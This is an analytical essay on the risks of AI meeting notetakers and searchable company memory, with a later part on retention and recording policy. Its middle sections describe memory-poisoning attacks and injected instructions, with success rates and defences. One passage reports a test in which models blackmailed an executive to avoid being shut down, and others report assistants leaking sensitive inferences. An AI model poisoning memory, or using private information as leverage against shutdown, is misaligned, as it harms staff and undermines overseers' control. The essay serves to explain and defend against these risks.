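Copilot uses only files that the user can already open, but this is a weak safeguard if sensitive files are shared too widely. For example, an HR manager might save the transcript of a meeting about severance pay in a folder open to the whole company. Few employees would find it there on their own, but Copilot may use it to answer anyone who asks about severance pay, without violating any permissions.

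Corrons (2026) warns in *Your meeting ended but the AI kept listening* that transcripts often end up in shared spaces that more people can open than the speakers realize. One of his examples is a call about a security incident in which staff list the weak points in the company's network. Corrons works for the security company Gen and gives no figures on how common the problem is.

Even a low rate of permission errors would expose many meetings. A company that records 500 meetings a week and sets permissions too widely on 1% of the transcripts would have 65 exposed transcripts in storage if it kept each one for 13 weeks, and 1,300 if it kept each one for five years.

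The only figures are for tl;dv, a notetaker with more than two million users. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a security researcher sampled 27,334 tl;dv meetings and found that anyone could view more than 1,000 of them, about 4%. tl;dv replied that public sharing is off by default and that customers had deliberately turned it on for these meetings, but it acknowledged that "public" can mean different things to different users. For example, someone who sends a client a link may not expect a stranger to find the same page.

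### Four harmless remarks

A company can set every permission correctly and still reveal a secret if the assistant combines what people said in different meetings. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect. Suppose a manufacturer's memory contains these remarks:

| Meeting | Remark |
|---|---|
| IT, September 3 | "Plan for 400 more email accounts by February." |
| HR, September 9 | "Somebody should find out how Dutch pensions work." |
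| Marketing, September 15 | "Don't print anything with our name on it for after January." |
| Finance, September 22 | "The CFO's in Utrecht again until Friday." |

Tomas, a sales representative who can open all four transcripts, asks the assistant whether anything big is happening in February. It replies that the company seems to be preparing to merge with a Dutch business that has about 400 employees, perhaps in Utrecht. If only one competitor fits that description, he can identify it. If either company's shares trade publicly, he could also trade on the information illegally.

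A rough calculation shows how much the combination matters. Suppose Tomas initially thinks there is a 1% chance of a merger, and each remark is five times as likely if a merger is coming. If the remarks are independent, the odds after n of them are:

odds of a merger = (1/99) × 5ⁿ

One remark raises the chance to about 5%, but all four together raise it to 86%. Before the company had a searchable memory, he would have needed to attend four departments' meetings or ask around to learn of all four.

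The assistant could also be wrong, since the company might instead be opening a call center in Utrecht and changing its logo. A false rumor backed by four accurate quotations could be hard to stop.

An assistant may share such a conclusion without being asked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who wants help with an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It then mentions the employee's possible job hunt in a report to his manager.

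Qiao and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 invented tasks of this kind. The models completed 98% of the tasks but disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two sources to 93.4% when it required five. With reasoning turned on, telling four models to include only what the task needed reduced their average disclosure rate from 81.4% to 69.8%.

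These rates suggest that a model that is good at finding connections won't reliably recognize which ones to withhold. They don't measure how often assistants leak such conclusions at work, because the researchers designed every task so that the model would come across the clues while doing what the user asked.

Giving each department a separate assistant would make the four remarks harder to combine, but someone could still question each assistant and put the answers together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) examines this risk when each AI agent holds only a harmless part of the data.

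An assistant that searches the web can also reveal pieces of confidential information to outsiders through its queries. In an example from *MosaicLeaks* (2026), one query is about a health company's patient satisfaction rate in a particular quarter, and another is about how 87% compares with the industry. Anyone who sees both can infer that the company's rate was 87%.

### Stolen accounts, tokens and suppliers

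Someone who steals the password to an employee's notetaker account can search the meeting transcripts for "acquisition" or "password" as easily as the employee can. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of criminals stealing a company's transcripts this way, but it may have happened, since companies often don't disclose exactly what thieves read.

Thieves can also reach meeting records through a connected app. Such apps use tokens, which let one program read data in another without asking for a password each time. In August 2025 Salesloft, whose AI chatbot turns customers' messages into sales leads, disclosed a security problem that involved stolen tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the hackers also took valid tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI. A notetaker that reads calendars and posts summaries in Slack typically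 relies on similar tokens, though Salesloft's chatbot isn't a notetaker itself.

Customers may have their data stolen from a company they have never heard of. Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, warned customers in November 2026 that hackers had accessed AI chat transcripts through a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to anyone. These were chats with an AI system, not recorded meetings. But several companies may process a single meeting, as they do with Granola, and a breach at any of them could expose it.

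The clearest security failure at a notetaker company is a flaw that a researcher demonstrated, not a known theft. *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* (BobDaHacker, 2026) describes how anyone with a tl;dv account could list every customer's meetings. The database held 181,874 meeting records from 84,312 users. About 1,000 of the meetings were in progress at any time, and their records included the code for joining the call. The researcher used these codes to enter two live calls, one of them a Malaysian education ministry presentation with more than 150 participants.

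BobDaHacker reported the problem in January 2026 and wrote that the database was still open in July. tl;dv says that it had fixed the original flaw and that the researcher later found a different one, which the company closed within 24 hours. It says its outside testers confirmed this. It also says the flaw did not expose private recordings or transcripts, and that the organizers had let the researcher into the live calls. With 150 people joining, an organizer could easily admit a stranger.

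A list of meetings can be sensitive even without transcripts. If it shows that executives of two rival companies held nine calls in a month with the same investment bank, a reader could guess that the companies are discussing a merger.

### How a false entry becomes a confirmed fact

An attacker can add false information to the memory as well as steal from it. Suppose a salesperson from Corvane, a supplier, says on a planning call in April, "As I understand it, we're now your preferred supplier." This isn't true, but nobody corrects him.

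1. The assistant saves the remark as a fact: "Corvane is the preferred supplier."
2. In May, Ingrid asks for a briefing before a purchasing meeting. The software retrieves the entry, and the briefing describes Corvane as the preferred supplier.
3. Ingrid repeats this in the meeting. The notetaker includes it in the new summary, this time under the name of a trusted employee.
4. In June, a colleague asks whether Corvane really has that status. The assistant finds entries from April and May and answers that two meetings confirmed it.

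Both entries come from the salesperson's remark, but to the colleague they look like independent support. This kind of memory poisoning needs no hidden text, and the salesperson may even have believed what he said.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual statement that someone called Alice had become an administrator. Both rewrote it as a firm fact every time, while a system that stored the original words never did. An AI agent that controlled access then granted every administrator-level request, although Alice wasn't an administrator.

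The wording mattered more than the source. When the memory contained "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted none of the unauthorized requests. When it stated this without "probably", they granted 81% of all requests in the test, and adding a forged reference to an official system made no difference. Removing "probably" can therefore change what happens next, as it can in summaries.

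The same failure occurred without an attacker when a true statement went out of date. When Alice lost her administrator role but the change never reached the memory, the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. It granted none when the correction appeared in the same conversation. Kwon's tests used only 16 requests in each of these conditions, and many of the models were old. But meeting memories will often contain outdated facts, because people rarely hold a meeting to correct what was said in an earlier one.

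### Success rates and what the attacker needs

The table shows how well researchers have poisoned assistants' memories. The ranges cover different models or memory systems.

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, conversations | A document that the user gives the assistant | Affected 41–74% of later conversations on a related subject |
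| Pulipaka and colleagues, actions | The same | Affected 3–66% of later tasks on a related subject |
| Yang and colleagues, basic text | Control of one item the assistant reads, such as an email | Affected at least one later task in 15–46% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues, refined text | The same, plus a description of the memory system and practice runs | Affected at least one later task in 30–71% of runs |

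In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings to plant false entries in AI assistants' memory. The attacker couldn't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false entries about the user's preferences and beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of these but only 6.5% of entries meant to trigger actions, often because it explicitly refused. Entries rarely affected requests on unrelated subjects. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each.

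In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a single planted text through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using five memory systems. Their results are direct evidence for the third step in the Corvane example, in which a false entry produces new ones. With the refined text, the assistant drew on at least one of these new entries in 37% to 63% of the later tasks where it retrieved false material. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make a false instruction look established, but they did not test this separately.

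A full memory offers some protection because the system may retrieve other entries instead of the false one. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, it affected none of the later tasks in one system and at most 5.3% in the others. In the most vulnerable system, however, it affected at least one task in 45% of runs. A company's meeting memory would hold far more than 50 conversations, but an attacker can word an entry to match the questions people are likely to ask.

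Attack success rates depend heavily on the setup. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) report an average of about 50% across six kinds of attack. They also found that agents which read and wrote memory more aggressively were easier to poison. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that a widely cited earlier result, in which attackers planted over 95% of their entries, was largely due to idealized conditions.

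None of these experiments used a meeting notetaker. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on attempts to manipulate AI memory for profit, so the threat also exists outside laboratories. But there doesn't seem to be a documented case in which a false entry in a meeting memory harmed an organization.

### Defending the memory

Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 carefully tested instructions not to form memories from outside documents, which reduced the share of false preferences and beliefs it stored to 1.2%. After the attackers adapted, the share rose to 15.2%, and on another model, Kimi K2.6, it rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. A meeting memory can't use this defense fully because it also has to save what customers and suppliers say.

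Kwon found that labeling doubtful entries works poorly. Agents granted 72% of requests when the false entry had no label, and still granted between 28% and 52% when it was tagged "unverified". Telling the agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but only because they referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right.

Checking a second source worked much better. When the agent could also consult a staff directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. The directory in the test was always accurate, unlike real ones. Still, Ingrid could have caught the false claim about Corvane by checking the company's purchasing records. The May summary would not have helped, because it was based on the same remark.

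### When the assistant itself misuses what it has read

An assistant with access to a company's records could also use them against the company or its staff, even if no attacker is involved. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from company email that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

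The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so these rates shouldn't be used to judge a current assistant. The tests do show that a model can use private information in a company's messages as leverage if it has a reason to.

Careless disclosure is a more ordinary danger. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks, such as writing an update for a manager or a customer. The models could search email, chats, calendars and meeting records, which typically contained four facts the recipient needed and four they shouldn't see. Depending on the model, 16% to 51% of the messages disclosed at least one sensitive fact. Another AI model judged the messages and agreed with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time.

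The models leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less when writing to people outside the company. They still sometimes made expensive mistakes, such as revealing a company's walk-away price during a negotiation. Larger models and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce leaks. Fu and colleagues tested models that are no longer the newest, so current assistants may do better.

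More useful messages tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 leaked something in the fewest messages (16%), but it included only 53% of the facts that recipients needed. GPT-5 included 93% of them and leaked something in 28% of its messages. A company can avoid part of this trade-off by giving the assistant only the transcript of the relevant call when it writes a recap for a customer. This also limits the damage from prompt injection.

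## Where the safeguards conflict

Limiting an assistant to one meeting's transcript reduces both the information it can leak and the harm an injected instruction can do. Few safeguards reduce two risks at once. If a company deletes transcripts quickly, there is less to steal, but the company may be unable to correct a bad summary and may lose its best evidence in court. Universities, governments and companies have published policies that resolve such conflicts differently, sometimes in opposite ways.

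### Deleting early and preserving evidence

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, deletes its own Teams recordings and transcripts after 21 days and Copilot prompts after seven, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The University of Manchester cut its retention period from 60 days to 30 in July 2026, partly because verbatim records contain informal remarks and personal details that it doesn't need. But organizers can recover an expired recording from the recycle bin for another 93 days, according to the university's *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days* (2026). A recording could therefore survive for 123 days, and a lawyer issuing a legal hold in the fourth month would need to know that it may still be in the recycle bin.

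Short retention schedules also encourage people to make copies. The University of Melbourne's *Meeting records* warns that Teams and Zoom may keep their output for as little as 30 days, and tells staff to download anything that captures a key decision and save it in a university system. The copy doesn't expire with the original, so somebody has to remember to delete it later, or to preserve it if there is a lawsuit.

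A deadline for deleting a recording can depend on when the minutes are approved as well as on a fixed number of days. The University of Illinois System's *Virtual Artifacts Guide* recommends keeping recordings of departmental meetings for up to 120 days or until staff have incorporated them into approved minutes, whichever is longer. Under this rule, the recording remains available while people are still arguing about what it contains.

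Harvard's *AI Assistant Guidelines* tell staff to delete transcripts they no longer need, but anyone under a litigation hold must preserve transcripts of meetings they host. As worded, this exception doesn't cover meetings they attended but a colleague hosted.

### Deleting the transcript and checking the summary

By November 2026 Microsoft had launched the Teams recap that saves no transcript. Microsoft says the summary stays in the organizer's online storage for 120 days by default. If the summary reports that engineers approved a design they had only discussed, nobody can look up what they said. In its documentation on temporary transcripts, Microsoft acknowledges that while discovery can't retrieve the transcript, Copilot can't answer questions about the meeting afterward either.

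Organizations can avoid much of this conflict by checking the written record before deleting the recording. The University of Bath's *Digital recording and transcription of formal meetings* gives everyone involved five days to verify the transcribed notes, after which the university deletes the recording. George Washington University's *Using AI in GW Meetings* tells staff to discard recordings and AI drafts as soon as the committee has approved its minutes.

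Foley & Lardner's *How Legal and Compliance Can Shape Governance, Retention, and Risk Mitigation* recommends that a person review AI notes for accuracy, but also remove informal comments and edit the notes to match the organization's "preferred tone". A reviewer following this advice might cut "I really don't like this" from the notes, and deleting the transcript would then remove the only proof of the objection. The person who objected should therefore check the final wording before the transcript is deleted.

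### Announcing the recorder and speaking freely

People need to know about a recorder to object to it, but announcing it also reminds them to be careful about what they say. Some policies tell them how. The University of Waterloo's *Meeting Bots & AI Transcription Tools guidelines* suggest saying, "I may keep things at a higher level for anything confidential or sensitive." Harvard advises staff to assume that their words may last indefinitely. This is sensible advice for protecting secrets, but it could easily lead an engineer to hold back an awkward doubt as well.

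Korn Ferry reports that 84% of professionals say they filter their comments when an AI tool is recording, but doesn't say where the figure comes from.

Secret recording might keep people talking freely until somebody found out, but then staff would have reason to be guarded in every meeting. A real right to refuse is fairer. UC San Diego's *Guidelines for Uses of AI Assistants* let any participant stop the recording. They also specify that Zoom's automatic notice isn't enough, because someone who objects to being recorded has to leave the meeting. Nobody should be punished at work for refusing to take part in a meeting with AI features on.

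A veto has its own problems. A manager who wants to leave no trace of a threat can use it as easily as a nervous junior can. In large meetings, somebody will often object. If each of 12 people independently had a 5% chance of objecting, the group would record only 54% of its meetings:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

A veto can also conflict with the needs of a colleague who relies on a transcript because of a disability. At UC San Diego, the objection prevails, and the host may have to arrange another accommodation. The University of New Mexico's *AI Meeting Capture* instead bars objections to recording that a documented accommodation requires.

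### Giving the assistant context and limiting what it can leak

The assistants that Porada and colleagues tested assigned tasks much more accurately when they had the organization's emails, slides and voice samples. But if a company provides all this, an attacker can reach more of its data through the assistant. The meetings add to that data. Holland & Knight (2026) lists merger talks, trade secrets, legal advice and calls about security incidents among the things a notetaker may capture.

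In a16z's *Everything is Recorded Now*, the investor David Haber argues that a model that has taken in two years of a company's internal discussions is "simply a better assistant" than one that has read only its documents. He offers no measurements to support this, and notes from earlier meetings barely helped the systems that Porada and colleagues tested. But those tests measured how well a system recorded the next meeting, and Haber is also describing an assistant that answers questions and does other work.

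A company could give the notetaker a list of the people and products likely to come up, without giving it access to anyone's email. That would probably fix many misspelled names, but not a wrong figure when the right one appears only in an email. Porada and colleagues didn't test such a list on its own.

### Letting staff read the record and keeping it confidential

Bridgewater, the investment firm that Ray Dalio founded, videotaped its meetings and let all its employees watch. According to Fortune's *Read Ray Dalio's Full Response to the New York Times Harassment Claims* (2016), the firm wanted people to see meetings "for themselves rather than through the spin of others." Junior staff could check what their bosses had said, but the recordings could also expose an employee's distress to strangers. The New York Times had reported that new hires watched a video of a manager breaking down in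 tears after Dalio and other executives confronted her.

At the other extreme, UC Riverside School of Medicine's *Policy on Recording and Transcription of Meetings* (2023) allows sharing only to prepare the minutes, unless the compliance officer approves further sharing in writing. This protects people like the Bridgewater manager, but a participant who thinks the minutes are wrong can't check the recording without that approval.

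A reasonable compromise is to give each attendee access to the record of only the part of the meeting they attended. This would have protected the manager from the new hires, and it would let her quote the executives. An employee whose colleagues discussed her in her absence would still need a separate way to ask for what they said.

### Four policies and who uses them

UC Davis' *Recording Meetings* lets staff record meetings only with their department head's approval, and only for rare exceptions such as a disability accommodation or training. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *AI Note-Taking Is Prohibited Effective Immediately* (2026) bans outside notetakers from company training sessions, mainly to protect trade secrets.

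UC San Diego and George Washington University have versions of an approach in which people choose whether to record and approve the notes. *AI Governance Card* (Abiola, 2025), which covers Maryland's state agencies, rates the tools as limited or minimal risk but still tells staff to decide each time whether to record. Indiana MPH's *AI Transcription & Recording Best Practices* (2026) also warns against "always-on" recording and makes unanimous consent the default.

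Microsoft's new recap keeps a summary and deletes the transcript. So far this seems to be more a product setting than a published policy for a whole organization.

**Recording everything and making it searchable.** Bridgewater recorded everything long before language models could search the recordings. In a report on its advisory work, the engineering firm Arup (2026) recommends transcribing every internal meeting by default and getting explicit consent for external ones. Haber writes that OpenAI records essentially everything, but gives no source.

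Mixed policies are hard to enforce because somebody has to label each meeting correctly. Haber expects companies to exempt sensitive meetings and staff to exploit the exemptions. Microsoft's *Empowering employees after the call* gives some support for this. At Microsoft, only organizers and co-organizers can start recording a meeting labeled "highly confidential". The company found that such limits can lead people to choose a less restrictive label, so the rule can leave the most sensitive meetings with less protection.

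### One safety meeting under each policy

Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles holds an hour-long meeting in March to decide whether to release a new battery. Leila, a test engineer, reports that two of 40 batteries overheated when she charged them below freezing, and she wants a delay. Kofi, who designed the battery, thinks new charger software has solved the problem. Hugo, who works for the cell supplier, says the cells are safe to charge at minus ten. Greta, who runs the product, decides to release the battery. Sam, the bicycle company's lawyer, joins for the last 15 minutes to advise on a warning label.

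The following February, a battery catches fire while charging in a cold garage. The owner is badly burned and sues in March, a year after the meeting.

| What exists by then | No recording | By choice, approved notes | Summary only | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila's warning | Her memory and any email she sent | Agreed wording | Whatever the model included | A transcript of her words |
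| Hugo's assurance | People's memories | Agreed wording | Perhaps, without his name | A transcript of his words |
| Sam's advice | Sam's own notes | Sam's own notes | Perhaps a line about the label | Fifteen minutes of text to redact |
| What a thief could take from this meeting | Nothing | About half a page | About half a page | Up to 10,800 words |

Without a recording, Leila has the test results but may have nothing that shows she argued for a delay. Greta may sincerely remember that everyone agreed. The company will also struggle to prove what Hugo said unless he ran his own notetaker, in which case the supplier could have the only transcript of the company's safety meeting. Indiana and Maryland forbid outsiders to run notetakers in their agencies' meetings, but a host can't see software on a guest's laptop. Leila might well speak most freely under this policy, or she might not speak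 up if she expects Greta to overrule her with no record of it.

Recording by choice works well if the group uses it carefully. The notetaker runs for 45 minutes, then Hugo leaves and somebody switches it off before Sam speaks. The notes record Leila's figures and her recommendation, Kofi's reply, Hugo's assurance and Greta's decision. Those four check their own parts before the company deletes the transcript. A year later, the customer can show that Greta knew about the overheating, and the company can show why she thought it was solved and what its supplier had promised. But Hugo might have refused to be recorded, or Greta might have approved the notes by herself and removed the argument.

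A summary without a transcript could be worse than no record. Suppose the model writes, "The team reviewed cold-weather charging and agreed to release with a warning label." The customer will use this to show that the company knew of a danger. Leila, who didn't agree, has to contradict what looks like an official document, and Kofi has no record of his reasons. Hugo could also have influenced the summary by calling his assurance the "key takeaway", and nobody could check how much of the discussion supported it. Leila may be as guarded as she would be with a full transcript, but she would have no transcript to prove that she disagreed.

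If the company keeps everything and the transcript names the speakers correctly, Leila can quote her warning and the company can quote Hugo. Microsoft lets its own staff opt out of being identified as speakers in transcripts. Opting out might reassure Leila in March, but it would make it harder for her to prove a year later that the warning was hers. Sam's advice is also at risk if the software emails the whole transcript to everyone invited, including Hugo.

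Greta might settle the decision with Kofi before the meeting, as some Federal Reserve governors did with Greenspan. A thief who gets into her account could read the records of this meeting and every other meeting she can access. If the assistant can search those records while it writes Hugo's recap, an instruction he hid in the call might make it include the price the company pays his competitor.

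A company that records every meeting may not keep every recording. Microsoft's own recordings expire after 90 days by default, so under that setting the transcript would have disappeared about eight months before the fire. The company would have taken on the risks of recording everything without having the evidence when it needed it. For safety decisions, it makes more sense to keep the approved notes for as long as the product is in use.

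### Different rules for different meetings

A brainstorming session needs little more than a list of ideas at the end, so a transcript adds risk without much benefit. UC San Diego's guidelines warn that AI assistants may not suit meetings where people expect open deliberation.

Boards usually want to keep only the approved minutes. OnBoard's *Recording Privacy FAQ* describes a workflow in which the company deletes the recording, transcript and outlines together once the minutes are final. According to Korn Ferry, a director at one board meeting had the recording paused before he read a statement. The minutes should at least note that he read a statement.

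Organizations disagree most about disciplinary meetings. A.T. Still University's *Guidelines for Using AI for Note Taking in Meetings* strongly discourage AI notes in these meetings. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) bars Teams recordings and transcripts from investigations of staff, even as evidence. These rules protect the privacy of everyone involved, but they can leave an accused employee with only the employer's notes. Bath's procedure seems fairer because it requires the employee's consent and lets them check the text. An employee's wish for a recording arguably outweighs a manager's preference not to have one.

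Whether a public body must keep an AI summary can depend on how people use it. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats a summary as a likely federal record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account of a meeting. Notes that one official keeps only as a reminder probably don't qualify. Forwarding a recap to colleagues could therefore create a federal record. Agencies may destroy a record used only to produce a later one as soon as the later one exists, which seems to cover a transcript used to write minutes. New Zealand Government guidance similarly requires agencies to manage a summary as a record if it replaces minutes or supports a decision.

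Public bodies sometimes need the recording itself. The NSW Government's *Recording virtual meetings* suggests that minutes are enough for low-risk meetings, but that a recording may have to be the main record when the subject is contentious. Illinois requires public bodies to make a verbatim recording of their closed sessions and keep it for at least 18 months. Most company lawyers would switch the recorder off for those discussions, but Illinois requires a recording because the public isn't there and a judge may later need to check what officials did.

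### Recording by default in safety-critical and public work

One argument for recording by default is that nobody knows in advance which meetings will matter. The release meeting looked routine in March. If a group decides each time, the people with the most to lose from a record may also have the most say over whether to make one. Recording by default takes that choice away from them and gives an engineer who raises a concern proof that she did. The public also has a stronger claim to know how officials reached a decision than competitors have to know how a company chose a battery.

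The main argument against recording safety meetings is that they exist to bring out doubts before an accident. If recording makes one engineer keep a correct doubt to herself, having better evidence afterward does little to make up for that. People may also move the discussion to places where it isn't recorded.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, argued on a call with NASA that it was too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers muted the line for about half an hour, overruled the engineers, and then recommended launching. Investigators had to reconstruct the call largely from testimony, so a recording would have helped them. A recorder on the shared line would have missed the half hour that mattered most, but one in Thiokol's conference room would have captured it.

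Aviation compromises by recording everything pilots say in the cockpit but restricting who can hear it. US law bars accident investigators from releasing the audio, and people suing over a crash can get it only if a judge decides they need it for a fair trial. The recorder also overwrites old sound after a set number of hours, which works because a crash usually comes soon after the conversations that explain it. A bicycle company can't fully copy this. It can promise Leila that managers won't use the transcript in her review, but it can't promise that a court won't order its release, and an accident involving one of its bicycles may come years after the relevant meeting.

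For most safety reviews, a good default is therefore a written record of each objection, in words the objector has approved, with the reply and the decision. A company could also record the formal presentation of test results, where people have prepared what they will say. Public bodies have a stronger reason to record the whole meeting, particularly when the public attends and speakers have little privacy to lose.

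### Tested measures and professional judgment

Researchers have mainly tested the technical measures. Giving an assistant more context, requiring approval for messages to outsiders, and checking its memory against an accurate staff directory all helped in simulated tasks. Labeling a doubtful memory "unverified" and asking an AI model to spot omissions from medical notes worked badly.

The rules that make up most published policies have much less evidence behind them. No published trial seems to have tested whether unanimous consent protects candor, whether a 30-day limit prevents more harm than a 90-day one, or whether people speak more freely when they know the transcript will be deleted after they approve the notes. Lawyers, archivists and privacy officers have chosen these rules by judgment, often for good reasons, and the duties to preserve evidence and obtain consent are law whether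 or not anyone has tested their effects. Microsoft's observation about labels comes from experience with its own staff and includes no figures.

Human approval would be one of the easier safeguards to test. Before deleting the transcripts of 100 meetings, a company could have two people who weren't involved list every objection in them, then count how many appear in the AI drafts and how many in the approved notes. If the drafts contained 80 objections and the approved notes only 50, the people approving the notes would be removing dissent that the software had kept.
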